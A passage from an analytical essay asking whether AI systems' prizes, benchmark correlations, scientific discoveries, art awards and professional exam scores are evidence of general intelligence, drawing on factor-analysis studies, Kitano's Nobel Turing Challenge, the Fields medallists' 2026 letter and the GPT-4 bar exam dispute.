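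If checking matters most, success at a very hard checkable task is good evidence of ability at other checkable tasks but weak evidence for the rest. This would explain why models became so good at mathematics and programming while people could still wonder whether they could plan a wedding. Wang's account differs on fields that are easy for people but have no clear test. He would expect machines to do well in them once somebody supplies the know-how.

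This explanation supports Wang's claim about AI research better than his own does. Yudkowsky includes making better AI among the things one can test, and Understanding AI suggests that the proof resembles the mathematical optimisation that improves models. Researchers can measure whether a new training method reduces a model's errors, though this may take weeks of expensive computing, and they have no such test for whether they are studying the right question.

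### How factor analysis works

All of these explanations rest on a few striking cases. Researchers have also studied large groups of models to see whether those that do well on one test generally do well on others. They mainly use factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work on schoolchildren.

The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. With twelve tests, there are 66 pairs.

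The next step is to work out how much of the pattern in these correlations a single hidden factor could produce. Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. If one factor is responsible, each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings on it, and loadings of 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C fit exactly. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81, 64 and 49 percent, an average of about 65 percent.

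Real correlations don't fit so neatly, so the researcher subtracts what the factor predicts and looks for a pattern in what remains. If two law tests are still correlated, for example, there may be another factor for legal knowledge. The researcher can always extract one more factor, and therefore needs a rule for stopping. A common rule, parallel analysis, is to apply the same procedure to tables of random numbers and keep only the factors larger than chance would normally produce.

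The arithmetic doesn't supply a name for a factor, so "general ability" is the researcher's interpretation.

### What the models' scores have in common

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) was later updated with scores from March 2024. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. The 12 tests covered common sense, school mathematics, history, law, health and similar subjects. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

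Their results seem to strongly support inferring general ability from mathematics. The best indicator of the general factor was a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics, with a loading of 0.96. But these were exam questions, which are very different from research, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

The correlations may also be higher than the true relationships between the models' abilities. Some of the tests had more than 1,000 questions, which reduces random error. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. Most of the tests also depended heavily on reading and stored knowledge. Ilić and Gignac therefore avoided calling their factor "intelligence". They allowed that it might be only achievement, as when one pupil does better than another in every subject because of better schooling.

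They also found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) goes further and argues that such a factor is best understood as a stand-in for size. Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 sets of puzzles, such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between puzzle sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted from each score what the model's size predicted.

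The remaining 0.48 is not small, since psychologists find about the same figure in people. Kearns's other main evidence is that the factors changed when size was included in the analysis. An ordinary analysis gave one dominant factor, with 72 percent of the shared variance, while the one with size gave two large factors, with 41 and 36 percent, and a smaller one with 14 percent. However, the analysis with size also replaced the usual straight-line relation between ability and scores with a curve. When Kearns kept the curve and left size out, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, so the curve seems to have caused the split.

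Even if Kearns is right about size, the models may still have general ability, and size might be its cause. A weightlifter is still strong even though his strength comes from large muscles. The worry behind the imaginary IntelliBench is more serious, because correlations between familiar tests can't show whether size helps on unfamiliar ones.

### Zhu's study of recent models

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 6, 2026. The leaderboard covers 421 configurations, each a model at one effort or reasoning setting. Eight of the 12 benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents and following instructions, and the other four imitate paid work. The main results depend on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12.

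All 12 benchmarks correlated positively with one another, at 0.79 on average. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than random data usually would, kept one. That factor explained as much variance as 9.5 benchmarks, while the largest factor in random data rarely exceeds about 1.8. The second factor explained as much as 0.9 of a benchmark, below its random-data threshold of about 1.6.

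Models released later tended to score higher on this dominant factor, and release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in it. Zhu then removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicted and repeated the analysis, extracting three factors each time so that the largest factor's share of the common variance could be compared. That share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent.

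Zhu had decided beforehand to count only a fall of at least 15 points, so this fall of 14.9 just missed. The uncertainty matters more than the exact threshold, because the data are compatible with anything from no fall to one of more than 30 points. When Zhu used only one row for each underlying model, the fall was 24.1 points.

Zhu's predictive test is more relevant to prizes. Zhu predicted scores on one benchmark from scores on the other 11, fitting a formula to four-fifths of the configurations and testing it on the remaining fifth. For the four work benchmarks, the average of a model's other scores predicted 77 percent of the variation, and three factors predicted 81 percent.

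The improvement is small but unlikely to be luck, and seven of the eight other benchmarks also showed one. A model's scores therefore contain some information about its particular strengths that is lost in a single average. This is compatible with parallel analysis finding only one factor worth keeping, because a weak pattern can slightly improve a prediction without being large enough to stand out from random numbers in a table of 96 rows.

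The improvement is less certain. It appeared when Zhu used weighted sums of scores, but it reversed with decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall. When Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so we don't know how well academic scores alone would have predicted work.

The 77 percent figure is the best statistical evidence for Wang's side. An argument from the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker, though, because it relies on one spectacular success. Zhu's formula used 11 scores for each model and had already been fitted to dozens of other configurations' results on the hidden benchmark.

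### Reasoning, knowledge and the form of the question

A strong general factor could also mean that the tests aren't measuring different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. The researchers found no such difference, either among models released before October 2024 or among later ones.

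We would expect this if one general ability accounted for both. We would also expect it if a model trained on enough text could pass the reasoning tests from memory, in which case the correlations might mostly reflect how much text the models were trained on. We can't tell from the rankings which explanation is right.

Some benchmarks also measure something other than what their makers intended. BBQ, for example, was designed to detect social bias. In a typical example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. This makes sense, since a model might answer "John" because of social bias or just because it reasons badly.

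Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge tended to agree even when they covered different subjects. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. The mathematical prizes also share a format, which is another reason not to count them as independent evidence.

### What a correlation between models leaves out

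Even a very high correlation across models doesn't show that any one model is equally good at different things. The invented scores below, out of 100, illustrate why.

| System | Released | Mathematics | Planning an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2024 | 40 | 14 |
| Model B | 2024 | 50 | 10 |
| Model C | 2025 | 60 | 24 |
| Model D | 2025 | 70 | 20 |
| Model E | 2026 | 80 | 34 |
| Model F | 2026 | 90 | 30 |
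| Typical adult | – | 30 | 80 |

Across the six models, mathematics and planning scores correlate at 0.86, higher than the average correlation in any of these studies. Yet model F, which has the highest mathematics score, is far worse at planning than a typical adult. The correlation doesn't reflect this because it depends only on how the models score relative to one another on each test, so it would be the same if every planning score were 50 points higher.

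The correlation in this example comes entirely from release date. Each year's models are better than the previous year's at both tasks, but among models released in the same year, those better at mathematics are worse at planning. Someone who hears that model F has won a mathematics prize could correctly infer that it plans better than model A, but they could have inferred the same from the models' release dates. If they are choosing between E and F, E is the better planner.

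Real models released at the same time probably don't trade one ability against another like this. Kearns and Zhu both found that much of the common pattern remained after they controlled for model size or release date. Winning a prize is therefore probably some evidence that a model will do better than its contemporaries on other written tests, but weaker evidence than one would infer from an average correlation of 0.79.

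None of the four studies included a physical task, so they don't cover LeCun's examples. Ilić and Gignac did not test spatial ability or short-term memory. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it, and Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model can finish in a single reply. None of the studies tested whether a model could learn something on the job and still know it a month later. Any general factor they found therefore applies only to short tasks that a model can do on a computer.

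The benchmarks are also much easier than a Millennium problem. A pattern among benchmark scores may not hold for problems that hard, especially when the solution came from a long project with expert help and the scores came from standard test runs.

### Forecasting from prizes alone

Forecasts could settle much of the dispute. Forecasters would see only the prize results and release dates of a set of models, and would predict the models' scores in fields their developers had not trained them for. Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so the tests would have to be written after the models were finished. The forecasters would also have to publish their predictions before anyone ran the tests.

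Other forecasters would work from release dates alone, to show how much the prize results improve predictions. Suppose their predictions miss by 12 points on average. If knowing the prize results reduces the error only to 11.5, prizes are nearly worthless as evidence about other fields. If it reduces the error to 6, Wang has a strong case.

Zhu's predictive test is a good model for this, but the organisers should hide a whole field instead of a single benchmark. The main practical difficulty is that few models have produced prize-level results, far fewer than the 96 configurations Zhu needed to detect an improvement of four percentage points. Contests like First Proof, which score every entrant, would help.

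The choice of fields matters too. Planning a wedding would be a useful test because it is fairly easy for people but can't be checked automatically. Wang should expect prizewinning models to do it well if they have the right know-how, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about automatic checking gives no reason to expect this. Loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen has a clear test of success, so if prizewinning models learned to do it quickly with a robot's body, that would count against LeCun's view. If they planned weddings well but loaded dishwashers poorly, the important division would be between physical and mental work, and automatic checking would matter less than Yudkowsky's argument implies.

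A more direct test of Wang's claim is to supply what he says is missing. A tester could give a prizewinning model working tools, a fixed number of practice attempts and the manuals that a new employee receives. If the model still did worse than a competent new employee with the same help, it lacked more than know-how, plumbing and experimentation.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed something similar in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. As Ilić and Gignac recount, he wanted experts on human intelligence to write a new set of IQ tests for the machine. In the easier version, programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests, as they had for *Jeopardy!*. In the harder version, the machine would have to organise the information for itself, and Detterman would have counted a machine as intelligent only if it passed this version.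 If Wang is right, a machine should pass the easier version, since it lets people provide the know-how that a field requires.

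## Awards that depend on judgement: scientific discovery and art

Machines have advanced fastest in fields where a computer can check the answer. Nobel committees and literary juries have no answer to check against, so they have to judge how important or good a work is. If machines began to win these awards, automatic checking could no longer explain all their success. But winning also depends on the judges, who may be wrong or may like a work for reasons that have little to do with its maker's ability.

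Copernicus's sun-centred model of the solar system predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older earth-centred one, so a prize committee in the 1540s that judged by accuracy would have rejected it. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concludes that it can take decades or more to verify a correct idea. Until then, whether the idea survives depends on a kind of judgement that nobody can yet spell out, let alone turn into a training signal.

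Mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof quickly, but not to judge whether the theorem matters. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates imagines an AI that proves that the square of any number divisible by two is divisible by four, then that the square of any number divisible by three is divisible by nine, and so on. Every proof would be correct, but a sensible jury wouldn't give a prize for another result that followed the same pattern.

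### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, made the best-known attempt to use such an award as a target for machines. In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), he proposed building a system that could make Nobel-worthy discoveries in biomedicine. He argued that researchers can't keep up with more than a million new papers a year, and that their habits of language and classification bias how they see the data. He contrasted this aim with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because he wanted a system with abilities beyond any person's.

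*Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) widened the project to other sciences and set a deadline of 2050. The machine has to do research with a high degree of autonomy and make discoveries at scale. It also has to choose its own research topics and explain to other scientists what it found, how, and why it matters. Kitano calls the prize itself a symbolic target and wants a continuous flow of discoveries. This makes his challenge a better measure than the prize, which a scientist can win with a single discovery.

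The "Turing" in the name refers to whether anyone could tell such a machine from a top human scientist, a question Kitano leaves open. He gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously without knowing who he was. A developer could similarly invent a scientist and publish a machine's work under that name. Kitano would consider the challenge practically met once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was a person.

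The committee's confusion would be poor evidence of autonomy, which Kitano also asks for. The committee could be just as confused if a team of people had chosen the problem, rescued the failed experiments and written the papers, then given the credit to a machine. Judges who see only the finished work can't tell how much help went into it. Kitano is stricter about this elsewhere in the same paper. He describes two robots, Adam and Eve, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes and screened drugs for neglected diseases, as automated but not autonomous, because people had designed both the problem and the procedure in detail.

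Kitano's plan for reaching the goal relies heavily on search. Human scientists pick the hypotheses they expect to be most important, and he thinks this leads them to miss discoveries that come after a series of dull ones. His machine would generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, whatever their apparent value. He admits that science is harder to search than a board game. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, but there is no limit to the number of scientific hypotheses. The published record also contains errors, and experiments take time and money. He would therefore start with molecular biology, where many hypotheses have the same simple form, such as "one molecule acts on another".

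Human researchers have also made prizewinning discoveries through accident or systematic search. The conducting polymer work that won the 2000 chemistry prize began when an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of a chemical, which Kitano describes as a random step outside the usual search range. Cristianini, in *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, adds that researchers found the malaria drug artemisinin and the early antibiotic prontosil by systematic screening, and that both led to Nobel Prizes. So a machine could make a prizeworthy discovery by large-scale search without being able to do much else. Choosing the topics and defending the results would require broader ability, but the Nobel committee doesn't test winners on either.

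### What scientists expect

In Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (October 2025), Ross King, a Cambridge researcher who helps to organise the challenge, calls it "almost certain" that machines will succeed and says the only question is whether it will take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research laboratory FutureHouse, expects a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030 at the latest.

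Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI was more doubtful. He and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents and found that they completed specific research tasks about 70 percent of the time, but whole projects, from idea to final report, only 1 percent of the time. A fairly small improvement at each step of a project could close most of this gap. If a project has 13 steps in a row and an agent has a 70 percent chance of getting each one right, it will finish about 1 percent of projects (0.7¹³). With a 95 percent chance, it will finish about half. This is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent. The agents in the study were much weaker than those of late 2026.

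Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks machines will struggle to ask fresh questions because they know the world only through data people have given them. The feature cites a model that predicted how a planet orbits its star without learning the physical laws behind the orbit. This is a good reason to distrust accurate predictions as evidence of understanding. It is less clear that a machine needs experience of its own to ask good questions, since physicists ask good questions about the inside of stars without having experienced it.

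For *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, Grove (2026) put that question to several laureates at their annual meeting in Lindau in July 2026. Michael Levitt, who won the chemistry prize in 2013, said that AI had gone from junior assistant to colleague, and expected robots to do all experiments within ten years. Craig Mello, a laureate in medicine, thought AI might eventually run whole research programmes without people. Omar Yaghi described giving ChatGPT a page and a half about his laboratory's crystals. Most of its suggestions were obvious, but a few would never have occurred to his team, and after two weeks and three rounds of experiments they had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported. Even so, Yaghi doesn't expect AI to matter more than people to a Nobel-winning discovery in his lifetime.

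Two of the laureates were more sceptical. Walter Gilbert pointed out that big discoveries come from unexpected experimental results, and he worried that models trained on published papers repeat the papers' errors. Stefan Hell argued that discovery includes recognising a finding's importance and showing others how it changes the field. He compared a machine that lacked this ability to Leif Erikson, who reached America almost 500 years before Columbus without changing the world.

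Hell's comparison combines recognising that a result matters with changing the world, and an assessment of ability should keep the two separate. Recognising a result's importance is a cognitive skill, and a machine that produced a thousand findings without noticing the one that cured a disease would clearly lack something. But whether a discovery changes the world also depends on its audience. Even an explorer who understood exactly what he had found might have made no difference in the eleventh century. A machine could fail Hell's test because its audience ignored it, just as human scientists' reputations affect how others receive their work.

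### Why the 2024 prizes went to people

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the physics prize went to two pioneers of artificial neural networks. *El test de Einstein* (El País, 2026) wrongly credits the protein prize to robots, and expresses mock sympathy that they still got no respect after winning it.

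The rules would have excluded a machine anyway. Alfred Nobel's will refers to the "person" who made the discovery, and today only living people and, for some prizes, organisations are eligible. Cristianini wonders whether the category of organisations might one day include AI, since the peace prize already goes to bodies that aren't human.

But the committees also had a better reason than the rules for honouring people rather than machines. In chemistry, they honoured the invention of a method for predicting a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids, a problem that dated back at least to the 1970s. People chose that problem, designed and trained AlphaFold, and then used it as an instrument to predict structures for almost all of the 200 million known proteins. Even if the committee had been free to honour AlphaFold and had done so, the award would have been almost no evidence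 of general intelligence, because AlphaFold can only predict the structures of molecules.

### General relativity from a library of 1911

Hassabis has proposed a test for the kind of discovery that AlphaFold didn't make. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he thought existing models couldn't generate hypotheses at that level and that AGI was five to eight years away. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes a version from May that uses a cut-off before 1905 and tests for special relativity.

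Asking a machine to rediscover general relativity is appealing because it calls for a new concept instead of the answer to a question someone else has already made precise. But the examiners would already know the right answer, unlike a real prize committee. Physicists took years to accept general relativity. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts that Einstein first showed that the theory explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, a drift of 43 arcseconds per century. The theory also predicted that the sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919. An examiner today could skip these checks and compare the machine's equations with Einstein's.

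That makes the test easy to mark but also easy to invalidate. If the machine wrote 10,000 theories and an examiner picked the right one, the examiner would have supplied the judgement the test was supposed to measure. The machine should have to choose one theory itself and explain its choice.

The choice of 1911 also gives the machine a head start, because a complete library of the period would include Einstein's early work on general relativity. He had the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects in 1907, and in 1911 he published a first calculation of the bending of starlight, which gave half the correct value.

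Nobody has yet run the test with a model close in size to the best current ones. Berecki reports in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* that a project called Machina Mirabilis tried to get relativity and quantum physics out of an AI restricted to knowledge from around the start of the twentieth century, and failed. Such failures are weak evidence because there is so little old text to train on, and a modern model trained on so little text would probably be bad at ordinary physics too. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a similar model for Polish, describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 280 times as many.

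According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test is far too hard, because Einstein was so exceptional that a machine able to match him would be superintelligent, not just generally intelligent. He is right that failing the test can't show a lack of general intelligence, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed it.

Hassabis could reply that by AGI he means a system with the full range of abilities that human brains have shown, including Einstein's. This definition is coherent, but no individual person would meet it, and passing his test wouldn't show that a machine does. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports his complaint that current systems are inconsistent across domains and sometimes fail at simple mathematics. A machine could rediscover general relativity and still have this problem.

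Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested a more practical version in 2025. He would test a model on a recent discovery that it can't have learned about and see whether it begins to ask the right questions. This would avoid the shortage of old text. Examiners could also use many discoveries of different sizes, including ones that an ordinary good researcher might have made, so the test could measure levels of ability below Einstein's.

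A case from November 2026 shows how much harder it is to judge a theory when there is no known answer to check it against. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page paper on quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum physics. He had used about 400 million tokens working with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the effort, that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". OpenAI had supplied the computing power, so Altman was not a neutral judge. The theory reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes, but a wrong theory could do the same, and nobody has the experimental evidence to decide between the rival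 approaches.

### Whether solving problems is the point

Mathematicians have begun to argue about whether their famous problems still measure what they care about. On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, signed by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. By September 16, more than 7,200 people had added their names.

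The medallists say that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, because solving it required them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. If companies release proofs faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems grows faster than understanding does. Tao thought the Riemann proof was an example of this. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he says that mathematicians learned "almost nothing" from it and compares the method to strip-mining.

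Two of the critics used Everest to make the point. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, said that being airdropped on the summit is very different from climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Eugenia Cheng later went further, comparing the Riemann proof to a helicopter flight up the mountain and concluding that the proof isn't mathematics at all.

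Leading mathematicians don't all agree about the goal of mathematics. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He includes himself in the second group and didn't want to tell its members that their temperament was wrong. But he accepts that people learn from trying to solve a problem. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences between successive cubes. He made no progress on the theorem, but years later he understood those sequences much better than he otherwise would have.

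None of this shows that the machines lack ability, because a proxy can be a bad goal and still be good evidence about whoever achieves it. A baker judged by the number of loaves he made might bake far more than anyone could eat, but the loaves would still show that he could bake. The medallists begin their declaration by accepting that language models can now solve major problems in many fields. Another Fields medallist, Richard Borcherds, admits that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does, according to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*.

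However, this reply covers only the ability to find proofs. When a person solved a famous problem, other mathematicians could safely assume that the solver also understood the solution and could explain it, teach it and say what to try next. The medallists' complaint suggests that this assumption may fail for machines. If so, a proof is weaker evidence of those abilities than it used to be.

Machines may still have these abilities. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the researcher M. Levent Doğan asks why we should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but not at understanding them. Claude and several Anthropic employees soon produced a much shorter version of the Riemann proof, which slightly supports his side, since shortening a proof that much usually requires seeing which parts matter. A lecture that taught number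 theorists to use the method themselves would be much better evidence. Tao proposed a similar standard at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. In Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he argues that a result succeeds when other people value it and want to use it in their own work.

### Prizes for pictures, stories and music

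Machine-made work has already won prizes in the arts, and the judges didn't always know how it was made. The human contribution to these works varied widely.

| Award | Work | The machine's part | The human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado State Fair, 2022: first place among emerging digital artists | Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Midjourney, an image generator, made the picture | At least 624 prompts, selection and retouching |
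| Sony World Photography Awards, 2023: winner of the open competition's creative category | Boris Eldagsen's *The Electrician* | An image generator made what looks like an old photograph | Prompts, selection and repeated reworking of parts of the image |
| Jiangsu youth science fiction contest, 2023: a second prize | Shen Yang's *The Land of Machine Memories* | An AI wrote the text | 66 prompts, and cutting a long draft down to a short story |
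| Akutagawa Prize, January 2024 | Rie Kudan's novel *Tokyo Sympathy Tower* | ChatGPT wrote about 5 percent, by her first estimate, mainly the replies of a fictional chatbot | Everything else |
| Grammy for best rock performance, 2025 | The Beatles' *Now and Then* | Software separated John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old tape | Writing, singing and playing the song |
| Academy Award for best actor, 2025 | Adrien Brody in *The Brutalist* | Software adjusted some sounds in his Hungarian lines | The performance |

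The last three awards are almost no evidence of what machines can do, because people did nearly all the work that the judges were assessing. In Kudan's prize-winning novel, a chatbot supplied only a few passages, as the words of a fictional chatbot. The Academy announced in April 2025 that the use of AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and that voters should consider how central people were to the creative work.

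Allen entered his picture under his own name "via Midjourney". The two judges didn't realise that Midjourney was an AI program, but said afterwards that they would have given the picture first place anyway. Eldagsen entered his image to find out whether photography competitions were ready for AI, and turned down the prize. Both juries clearly thought that the pictures deserved to win, but each artist chose his image from a great many, and that choice requires taste.

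A weak system can look strong if something picks out its best result, as with repeated attempts at a proof. Lean does this for proofs, but in the arts a person still usually does it, so the prize partly rewards that person's judgement. Shen's story is better evidence about the machine because he used far fewer prompts, although he also cut the draft heavily. Three of the six judges voted for the story.

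Juries can also mistake human work for machine work. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of an apparently headless flamingo in the AI category of a competition. The jury awarded it third place and the public voted it first, but the organisers then disqualified it.

### What blind readers prefer

Experiments with blind readers avoid some of these problems, because researchers can control who wrote what and how much selection took place. For a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, write poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. They used the first poems it produced, without choosing the best. In one experiment, 1,634 people each read five real poems and five imitations and guessed which were which. Their guesses were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse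 than chance, because they tended to take the imitations for real poems.

In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and on average they gave the machine's poems higher ratings. They rated a poem lower when told that a machine had written it, whether or not it had. Few participants read poetry regularly, and Porter and Machery think they liked the imitations because these were simpler and easier to follow. If so, the result is better evidence of what casual readers enjoy than of whether ChatGPT 3.5 could write as well as T. S. Eliot.

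A 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon answers part of this objection by including expert judges. Graduates of creative writing programmes and three leading AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them trained writers, compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower figures favour the human writing.

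The researchers then gave ChatGPT extra training on the complete works of individual authors. The experts now preferred the machine's passages for quality (odds ratio 1.87) and, even more strongly, for faithfulness to the author's style (odds ratio 8.16). The training and writing cost a median of $81 per author.

Narrow training explains the reversal much better than a change in general ability does, since the extra training taught the model to write like one particular author. On Chollet's view, the developers used data to increase the model's skill, and did so at little expense. The task also suited the machine, because the human writers were imitating somebody else instead of writing what they would have chosen, and a style is a pattern that a model can learn from an author's complete books.

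A blind preference is still evidence about the text. When trained writers repeatedly choose a machine's passages over those of their peers, it is implausible that they always recognise and reject machine prose. But these readers judged a page or two at a time, whereas the Akutagawa jury had to decide whether a whole novel was coherent and original, which nobody can tell from 450 words in an imitated style.

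## Professional exams and expert work

Most experts never win a prize. They get a licence by passing an exam, and clients trust the exam because people who pass can usually do the job. Machines now pass many of the same exams. Whether their scores also predict good work is a question of criterion validity. Long before a machine could pass a bar exam, two computer scientists proposed testing expert performance more directly.

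### The Feigenbaum test and the employment test

Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, adapted the Turing test for specialists. A judge from the US National Academies questions a machine and a fellow member in the judge's own field, such as astrophysics, without knowing which is which. The judge can set problems and ask for explanations or theories, as one might with a colleague. The game is repeated in two other fields, such as computer science and molecular biology. The machine passes if at least one of the three judges can't reliably tell it from the specialist.

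Feigenbaum deliberately left breadth out of his test. The organisers may restrict the conversation to a field's jargon, so that the machine doesn't need to understand ordinary language. He called a machine with one strong ability "partially intelligent", and imagined one that could create physical theories as well as Einstein but could barely handle everyday speech. Such a machine might pass his test without having general intelligence.

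A machine could also fail by being far more intelligent than humans. Feigenbaum noted that such a machine would be easy to identify because it would offer correct solutions that no human had reached. In 2003, for example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have shown that it came from a machine.

He also argued against expecting brilliance in mathematics to carry over to other work. From his window at Stanford he could see the medical school and the mathematics department, which had a Fields medallist. In a medical emergency he would want his colleagues to rush him to the medical school, because the doctors' knowledge would help him far more than the mathematicians' reasoning. Alexandr Wang would say that the mathematicians lacked only know-how, which is true, but without it they would be little help to a patient.

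Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a much broader test in 2005. His "employment test" requires programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his plan to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. The sample jobs in one of his lectures include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, so a machine that excelled only at mathematics would score poorly.

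Nilsson required only that machines be able to replace workers, not that they do so, partly because many jobs disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, favours his test and suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. This would make the test practical, but the original problem would return, because we would still need to know whether a machine that passes the exam can do the job.

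### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in around the top 10 percent of test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to find out where that percentile came from.

The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and the figure seems to have come from a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the February exam failed it in July, and they score much lower than July's candidates. Martínez estimated where GPT-4's score would fall in other groups.

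| People compared with GPT-4 | Percentile on the whole exam | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | about 69 |
| July candidates | about 68 | about 48 |
| First-time candidates | about 62 | about 42 |
| Candidates who passed | about 48 | about 15 |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last row is the most relevant to anyone choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer, and the essays, which make up half the exam, are the part most like a lawyer's work.

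Martínez also doubted the essay scores. The graders compared GPT-4's essays with good answers that Maryland had published, but didn't report using the official marking guidelines or being trained as bar examiners. At first, they also weren't grading blind. Martínez did reproduce the multiple-choice result, but he found that GPT-4 answered 70.9 percent of those questions correctly with a bare instruction and 79.5 percent with a prompt that included worked examples. Among candidates who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles for this half of the exam.

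VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who made the original estimate rejected his conclusion. GPT-4 almost certainly passed, since its reported score was 28 points above the usual pass mark. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the best current models would presumably do much better.

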